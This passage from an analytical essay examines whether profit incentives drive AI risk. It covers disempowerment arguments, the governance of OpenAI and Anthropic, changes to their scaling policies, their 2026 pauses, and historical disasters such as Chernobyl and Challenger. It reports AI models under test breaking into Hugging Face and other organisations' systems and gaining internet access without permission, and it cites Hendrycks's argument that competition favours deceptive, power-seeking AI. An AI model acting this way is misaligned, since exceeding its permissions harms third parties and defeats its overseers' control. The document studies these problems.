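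Critch replied that the owners would loosen their control deliberately. A board that reviews its AI's decisions slows the company down, so it tells the AI to stop asking for approval. Every board would prefer that all boards keep reviewing decisions, but they have no way to make such an agreement. The critics answered that an AI that keeps its board satisfied while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

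Much of this dispute is about how large a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income its owners save, and a small group of owners saves 95% because it spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else saves 99%. By the time everyone else's wealth has grown 10,000 times, the small group still has about 69% of its original share. On these assumptions, owners who spend more on human needs lose their share of wealth very slowly. But if reviewing an AI's decisions makes a company half as fast as its rivals, it could fail within a few years. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to reality.

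Governments could also step in. A few large states control most of the AI industry, and their leaders would want to survive as much as anyone else. With honest AI advisers, they would know what was coming and could force companies to slow down, much as they have so far avoided nuclear war. Critch answered that each step might be too small to prompt a response. By the time one country had gained a clear advantage from handing over control, its rivals would feel compelled to copy it. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race of this kind would end in human extinction this century.

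Kulveit and colleagues give a similar reply to the objection that people would notice. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that taxes and redistribution would solve the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people don't starve, but they depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. The researchers expect rules that limit AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because such rules give up some of AI's economic benefits. Companies therefore have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't.

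This reply shows that a government would have less economic reason to look after its citizens, but not that it would stop doing so. Retired people do little paid work, and political parties still compete for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Neither example settles the question, because pensioners and Norwegians live in countries whose governments still need workers and soldiers. As Kulveit and colleagues note, nobody has seen a society that could do without human labour. The share of US income going to labour had stayed near 60% for more than a century when they wrote, so their argument was a forecast.

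*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another part of the forecast, the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A deep recession or a political backlash against job losses could break that pattern. Such a break would help only if it came while voters could still change course, which again depends on how quickly they lose influence.

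### What alignment research could do

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Suppose a company replaces 10,000 employees with AI that does exactly what its shareholders want. Alignment reduces the risk that the AI will ignore or cheat the shareholders, but it does nothing for the 10,000 people who have lost their wages and their power to strike. It may even hasten their replacement, because owners will hand more work to an AI they can trust.

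Alignment research could still help the former employees in another way, by giving them loyal AI systems that help them follow complicated legislation, organise and argue their case before regulators. Kulveit and colleagues propose such AI delegates, among other measures, which are useful only if someone has worked out how to make AI loyal. But a delegate can only use the power its owner has. Even a perfectly loyal one could do little more than explain events to former employees who had already lost their political power, though if their votes still count, good advice could help them keep an income and a say in how companies use AI.

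## Whether a company can bind itself against profit

Company leaders who recognise these dangers can promise to be careful, and can organise their companies so that the promise is hard to break. The fifth premise of the argument that traces AI risk to commercial incentives is that such safeguards will fail once caution becomes expensive. Promises that cost a company little are a poor test of this premise, because the company will keep them whatever its motives. Since 2023, however, OpenAI and Anthropic have several times had to choose between caution and large amounts of money.

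### Why a founder might give up profits

In *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer explained why even a selfish founder might set up a non-profit when buyers cannot check the quality of what they pay for. Parents choosing a nursery, for instance, cannot watch the staff all day. If they suspect the owner will cut corners and pocket the savings, they will pay less. The founder of a non-profit can spend the savings only on things like a nicer office, which are worth less to the founder than cash. The founder is therefore less tempted to cut corners, and parents have more reason to trust the nursery.

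Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting corners saves 10 units but troubles the founder's conscience as much as losing 6 would. A founder who owns the company and can keep the 10 will cut corners. If the founder of a non-profit gets only half as much benefit from each unit, the saving is worth 5 to them, which is less than 6, so they will take care.

But the founder also gets only half the benefit of any other surplus. If a careless for-profit nursery charges 100 and costs 80 to run, its owner gains 20, or 14 after subtracting the guilt. A careful non-profit costs 90 to run, so it has to charge more than 118 before its founder is better off than that owner. Parents must therefore value the extra care at more than 18, although it costs only 10 to provide.

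Parents pay extra because the care protects their own children. An AI founder who wants to protect people other than customers has to rely on conscience and donors. Glaeser and Shleifer found that donors should prefer non-profits, because a gift has more influence on what a non-profit does.

A non-profit cannot sell shares in its profits, because it is not allowed to pay them out. If it needs more money than donors will give, it has to stay small or offer investors a return, which brings back the temptation that non-profit status was meant to weaken.

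### OpenAI's need for capital

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015 and announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave only about $130 million. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A year later it said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft put in $1 billion that July, more than seven times what donors had given in total.

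The non-profit's board kept control of the subsidiary, and OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. A cap this high hardly weakens the profit motive until a company has succeeded enormously. Someone who invested $10 million would gain from every extra dollar of return up to $1 billion.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so many of them stood to lose money. Loyalty to Altman and the board's poor explanation of its decision may have mattered as much. The directors had legal authority over OpenAI but could not stop its staff and its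 largest investor from rebuilding it elsewhere.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have given up control. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control, and it completed the conversion that October. The new company has no cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion, and the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors.

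The attorneys general required that OpenAI's directors consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance. These conditions are stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which requires directors only to balance mission and shareholders' interests. But officials who could have contested the deal imposed them, so they are better evidence that a state can bind a company than that a company can bind itself. The Foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's commercial success, because it owns shares in the company.

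Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, sued it in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken an enforceable promise.

OpenAI's history mostly fits the premise. The company gave up its non-profit form and then its cap on returns as it needed more capital, and it would have given up non-profit control as well if state officials had not intervened.

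### Anthropic's trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation and later added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of the company's directors. These shares pay nothing, and the trustees cannot sell them. The trustees therefore have financial incentives as weak as those of a non-profit, while the company can still raise money from investors.

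The trust has five seats, four of them filled. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

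On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The offering also changed who chooses the seven directors. The table takes the earlier arrangement from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post written less than three weeks before Anthropic filed its plans, and the later one from *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026).

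| Who chooses the directors | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of a board committee | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shareholders, with the founders holding most votes after the offering | 2 | 3 |
| Investors with preferred shares | 1 | 0 |

The founders are likely to control the committee whose consent the trust needs. Stock exchange rules normally require this committee to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on it. If the account of the earlier arrangement is complete, the trust used to choose a majority of the board freely and no longer can. Outside investors also lost their seat, so the offering moved power towards the founders.

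The founders' power comes from a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg reports that this power lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds the share. Until then, public shareholders cannot replace the board for missing a revenue target. The law on public benefit corporations also gives directors more freedom to turn down money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could also have considered the public.

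### Pressures that the trust does not remove

The people who control Anthropic have a lot of money at stake. NPR reports that each founder's shares were worth more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but each would still keep about $4 billion, and they may also want to earn more so that they can give more away.

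The founders could also remove the trust if all seven of them agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described to NPR a scenario in which the trust wants to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, and the founders and employees join forces to neutralise it. Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

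Short of that, the trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. Gadinis noted that it cannot make the company's everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board. Outside shareholders can do little to help the trust. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), investors who want a court to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. For a company worth over $1 trillion, that means tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but the public cannot.

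Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares, that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. It also said it might delay, restrict or withhold a model after assessing the danger. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. In his reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if this fails.

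He also put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, when it had $131 billion in hand. At the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026, $800 billion is nearly 12 years of revenue. Anthropic could probably afford to delay a model by a few months, but contracts on this scale make sense only if the company keeps growing fast. The law professor Ann Lipton, quoted in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), made the same point. She said the real constraint is Anthropic's need for money, whatever its founders and trustees want for society.

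Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure." A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants to start a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety. Some former allies no longer believe this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

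On paper, Anthropic has protected itself well against impatient shareholders, but it has much less protection against pressure from its rivals, its bills and the wealth of its own staff. Gadinis expects the listing to help in one respect, because investors will ask questions and a listed company must disclose more.

### What companies promised to do if rivals were careless

Both companies have also published rules about when they will hold a model back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous ability to the precautions a model would need. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up, in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with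 its Preparedness Framework, which set similar thresholds.

This kind of promise is easy to keep while everyone else is careful, but becomes expensive when a rival goes ahead without the same precautions. Both companies have changed what they would do in that case.

| Policy | What the company would do if rivals were less careful |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Keep its limits, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless development threatened imminent catastrophe |
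| Anthropic, October 2024 | Possibly lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, while acknowledging the risk and urging the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No special rule |
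| OpenAI, April 2025 | Possibly adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the danger had changed and saying so publicly |

The summary of Anthropic's February 2026 policy follows Time magazine's account. Time also reported that the company promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. It also sets out industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

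Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post recalled that in almost every conversation they had had with Anthropic employees on the subject, the employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

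There is a reasonable case for the change. If rivals carry on, a company that stops alone gives up its business for a limited gain in safety, as Gan found. But the new promise applies only to a company that thinks it is ahead. When several companies are close, each can sincerely believe that it isn't the leader, and then none has to wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader also has the least room for precautions when the race is close.

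OpenAI's clause has a similar weakness. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second may lower its own requirements, and a third may cite the first two to justify doing the same. The least careful company could set the standard for everyone. The clause could also, in principle, make companies more careful, since each would know that its own lapse would let the others lower their requirements. That works only if companies can see each other's precautions and care about maintaining the standard.

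Some checks remain at Anthropic. Sharma explains that the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a risk well enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already create much of the danger, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The company therefore has to make that excuse openly and persuade people with no financial stake. Sharma still asks who would settle a disagreement, and whether the arrangement would survive the financial pressure of a delay.

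Anthropic can also change the rules themselves. It lists five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision is natural when the technology changes this fast, and some changes may make a policy stricter. But a company that can change a limit in a few weeks can also loosen that limit when it becomes inconvenient.

OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then a new model called Astra had come close to the framework's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The written threshold does seem to have influenced the company in this case, because OpenAI gave the evidence about Astra as one of its reasons for slowing down. Since May, OpenAI has also had a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law.

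### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back several times in the second half of 2026. In July it paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not caught (OpenAI, 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*). Then OpenAI models under test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI described its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs could not restart until staff had moved them to safer systems. OpenAI gave no dollar figure but wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

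OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the system raises an alarm about a serious breach and they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, though the figure varies widely.

OpenAI paused a second time from September 20 to October 1, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and it reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use and again before release.

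During the second pause, OpenAI also delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised actions (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

These decisions count against a strict version of the premise. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop, and it accepted delays while its rivals were still developing. However, the two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, so they don't show whether OpenAI would accept falling a year behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The monitoring may be more significant than the pauses because it is an ongoing expense. If OpenAI keeps paying for it as competition gets tougher, that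 would be the kind of lasting self-restraint that the strict version rules out.

Commercial motives can explain much of the same behaviour. NPR reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, so the company may have to pay for the incident. Business customers also want agents that stay within their permissions.

Pausing may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with such a shortage can use some of the chips freed by a pause to serve customers, though it is unclear whether OpenAI did.

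The timing also favours the sceptics. OpenAI acted after its models had already caused trouble, and the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts that the report came out on September 29, during Altman's speech at an event where OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Training of the most capable models was still paused that day.

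Altman also postponed OpenAI's own share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private spares OpenAI daily pressure from the stock market, but the company still needs capital. Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

### Anthropic's restricted releases

When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. By September 10, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

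Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was to limit access to its Mythos models. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain or defend important systems. By November it was selling one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it.

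The restriction in April probably cost Anthropic more, because it then had no safeguarded version of the model to sell to everyone else. With Fable on sale, it loses only the customers who want the unrestricted version and don't qualify. The restriction also helps Anthropic avoid the lawsuits and regulation that would follow a wave of break-ins by criminals using its model, and banks and software companies that get early access to a powerful defensive tool may become loyal customers. The restriction shows that caution and profit can align, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when they conflict.

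A harder test began on November 30, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The pause suggests that Anthropic will do somewhat more.

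How much more the pause will cost Anthropic depends on how long it lasts. The pause covers general release, and training can continue. It began three weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, when the company had least need of a newer product. Anthropic had also collected the money from its share offering 11 days earlier. The cost will rise if a rival releases a better model during the pause.

Investors could add to the pressure. Tallarita expected the share price to react to safety decisions that hurt the business, and Anthropic's shares had already lost value before the pause. On November 28, Nolan reported that the company's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading to closer to $1 trillion.

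### Shared promises without penalties

A company might find it easier to keep a promise that its rivals have made too. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is the broadest recent attempt in the United States. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
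2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord creates no legal requirements, and Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed. A company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment if the finding becomes public.

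The chemical industry tried something similar after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies worried about their shared reputation and what governments might do. The main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, accidents and emergency planning. In its first decade, the programme relied on peer pressure and had no penalties or compulsory outside inspections.

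Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). US law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which let King and Lenox compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of production. The whole industry became cleaner, but members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could join for the reputation and leave the effort to others, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

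Their comparison may understate what the programme achieved. Non-members may have copied its practices, and the public reporting of toxic releases put pressure on members and non-members alike. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later estimated, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), that membership substantially reduced accidents at chemical plants. An accident can destroy the company's own plant and injure its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms people outside the company. That could explain why the programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

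The White House Accord is stronger than early Responsible Care in one way, because it calls for outside auditors from the start. If the chemical industry is a good guide, the accord is most likely to reduce incidents that also hurt the company responsible, such as a model breaking into a customer's systems. It is less likely to make companies spend money on preventing harm that would fall mainly on outsiders, unless the auditors' findings carry penalties.

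## Whether profit is the cause

The sixth premise of the argument from incentives is that the danger comes from the pursuit of profit and would ease without it. Some critics think any kind of competition would have the same effect, others worry more about rivalry between states, and others point to ambitious people who would take the same risks whoever employed them. All sides can agree about how dangerous AI companies are today, but they disagree about what would happen if the same laboratories belonged to a government or a charity.

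### Capitalism, competition and ambition

Elon Musk illustrated the danger of AI with a strawberry-picking machine that turns the Earth's whole surface into strawberry fields to increase its harvest. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang answered that technology companies already behave like this. The people who run a company can ask whether its course is a good idea, but in Chiang's view they learn under capitalism to leave that judgement to the market. He wanted companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, not to abandon it. He also doubted that superintelligent AI was a real threat, and worried more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He explained why profit-seeking companies might ignore harm, but he never argued that a laboratory without shareholders would build safer AI.

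The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, took the threat of extinction seriously and blamed capitalism for making it worse. He gave the example of Google, which rushed out its chatbot Bard over its staff's objections because Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's search engine. But some of his evidence points to ambition. A developer at a leading laboratory told him that the people in charge mostly expect AI to make money unnecessary, so they seek profit largely to raise funds, and their investors then press them for more profit. Lovely also quoted the AI pioneer Richard Sutton, who thinks that creating superintelligence will be the greatest intellectual achievement of all time. Someone with that motive would also want to build superintelligence in a government laboratory.

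In the Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* (2026), Robert Armstrong argued that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time". He doesn't regret this, because he thinks the profit motive usually serves the public well. He wants the law to make investors pay for harm. He predicted that investors would have Dario Amodei or Sam Altman sacked for being too cautious. That threat is weaker at Anthropic, where the founders now hold most of the votes on most matters. But investors can still put pressure on both companies by refusing to fund the next round. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round the month before the column appeared.

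Others think profit is only one form of a more general problem. Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, described situations in which competitors must sacrifice something they value to keep up, and all end up worse off. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs a filter, each farm earns $700. An owner who switches his off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. If every owner does the same, they all earn nothing.

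The owners in the example want money, but they would face the same trap if they didn't. If a thousand villages ran the farms to feed themselves and counted fish instead of dollars, each would still gain by switching off its filter. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander's reply to Chiang, lists capitalism alongside evolution and electoral politics as processes that reward one thing and neglect everything else people care about.

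*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. This is a good reply in the lake example, because every owner decent enough to keep a filter running makes the water cleaner. It is less reassuring when a single careless competitor can cause the whole disaster.

Hendrycks (2023) applied the idea of general competition to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection needs variation, some continuity between generations, and differences in how widely each variant spreads. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers copy and improve the ones that succeed. An AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so companies and armies that use the first kind may gain an advantage. Hendrycks therefore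 expects competition to favour deceptive and power-seeking systems, whether the competitors want money or military strength.

His evidence that competition has already made AI less safe is weaker. He points out that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, whereas modern systems learn for themselves in ways their makers don't fully understand. But the newer methods work much better, and a public laboratory with no rivals might have adopted them for that reason alone.

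Hendrycks also tells an optimistic story, which he considers very unlikely, about a trustworthy company that invents human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else bothers to compete. The AI in this story is safe because the company has good intentions and no rivals, even though it still charges for its product. This is hard to reconcile with the view that profit is the root of the problem.

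### Disasters without shareholders

The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant, and nobody stood to make a profit from it. Experts had recommended a safer type of reactor, the VVER, according to an article from IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers. But the authorities wanted many reactors, and only one Soviet factory could make the VVER's huge pressure vessels. They chose the inferior RBMK because builders could assemble it largely on site with concrete and piping from local suppliers.

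On April 25, 1986, operators began to shut down Chernobyl's fourth reactor. During the shutdown, they planned to test whether its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they had reached half power and disconnected the emergency cooling, as the test plan required, when the grid dispatcher asked them to keep the unit running because another power station was late starting up. The dispatcher did not let them resume the shutdown until 23:00. The disconnected cooling did not cause the explosion, but the delay left the test to a night shift that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes as inadequately prepared. The reactor exploded early the next morning.

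Secrecy made the danger worse. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, nobody had told the plant's operators how hazardous the RBMK reactor was at low power. Soviet investigators then blamed the operators at a meeting in Vienna that August, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's first report largely accepted their account. The agency's revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), placed more of the blame on the reactor's design. A state that designs, runs and investigates its own reactors has a reason to protect its reputation, much as a company has a reason to protect its share price.

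NASA made no profit from the space shuttle either, but it had promised frequent and cheap flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that NASA aimed for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. Astronauts were getting less simulator time, and spare parts were scarce. Commitments to customers added to the pressure. When one satellite owner asked for a later launch, NASA had to rearrange the cargo of four flights.

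The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals (O-rings) that had shown damage on earlier flights. NASA imposed a launch restriction because of this in July 1985, and a project manager then waived it six times in a row without the most senior officials knowing. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. The forecast for the launch was 26°F. Thiokol's managers first supported their engineers, then reversed their position. The Commission concluded that they did so at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion. Challenger broke apart the next day, 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

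*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, cites Challenger as a disaster that happened under little competitive pressure, because the space race with the Soviet Union had mostly ended. This leaves out NASA's attempt to offer internationally competitive prices for satellite launches and Thiokol's commercial interest in pleasing NASA. Even so, the pressure to launch came from a public agency that wanted to show its shuttle was ready for routine use.

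A clearer example of an accident without a profit motive is the leak of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people. The laboratory had no customers and did not compete on price, and investigators traced the leak to poor maintenance and a failure to follow procedure. However, the laboratory belonged to a weapons programme that was part of the rivalry between states.

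These cases prove that people can neglect safety without a profit motive, but they can't show whether profit makes neglect more common. They were selected from state projects that failed, with no count of the ones that went well.

### Races between states

A government might also take risks because it fears another government. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a military or political advantage. In each period, a state can deploy a new technology or wait until the technology is better understood. If it deploys, it can choose a more capable version, which makes it more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

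Their results depend heavily on enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. A much simpler, invented example shows why. Suppose a state is behind and expects that if it does nothing, its careful rival will win safely. If the state cuts corners, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and, if it avoids one, a 30% chance of winning. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's victory is worth 1 minus the enmity.

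| Enmity | Chance of winning by cutting corners, if no disaster | Value of waiting | Value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The state cuts corners only in the second row, where it hates the prospect of losing and has a real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is somewhat behind near the end of a race and can win only by cheating. A runner who is level with the leader has less need to cheat, and one who is far behind gives up. The danger can therefore fall when the trailing state catches up if enmity is high, but it rises if enmity is moderate.

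Risk compensation also appears in this model. A small safety improvement can raise the total risk, as it can with Trammell's single company. Between bitter enemies, safety improvements start to reduce the risk sooner, because they were already willing to deploy dangerous versions. The middle claim, that competitors use up part of each safety gain, can therefore be true without profit.

Stafford and colleagues give examples of such choices from the Cold War. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish. They also mention the physicists of the wartime bomb project, who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July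 1945. The project continued because of the war with Japan and its own momentum.

### Stronger profit motives in three industries

The best evidence about profit comes from comparing similar organisations with stronger and weaker financial incentives. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the 103 nuclear reactors in the United States to companies that sold electricity at market prices. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, who often let them pass costs on to customers. Some politicians feared the new owners would neglect safety.

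Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others. Her measures included workers' radiation exposure and unplanned events that could lead to an accident. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so a fault that stops it costs the owner money. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that the sales and the mergers that followed were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service.

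None of these reactors melted down, so Hausman's data provide little evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, which would mostly harm other people. Most of the sellers also had shareholders, so her study shows what happened when profit became more closely tied to performance, not when profit was first introduced.

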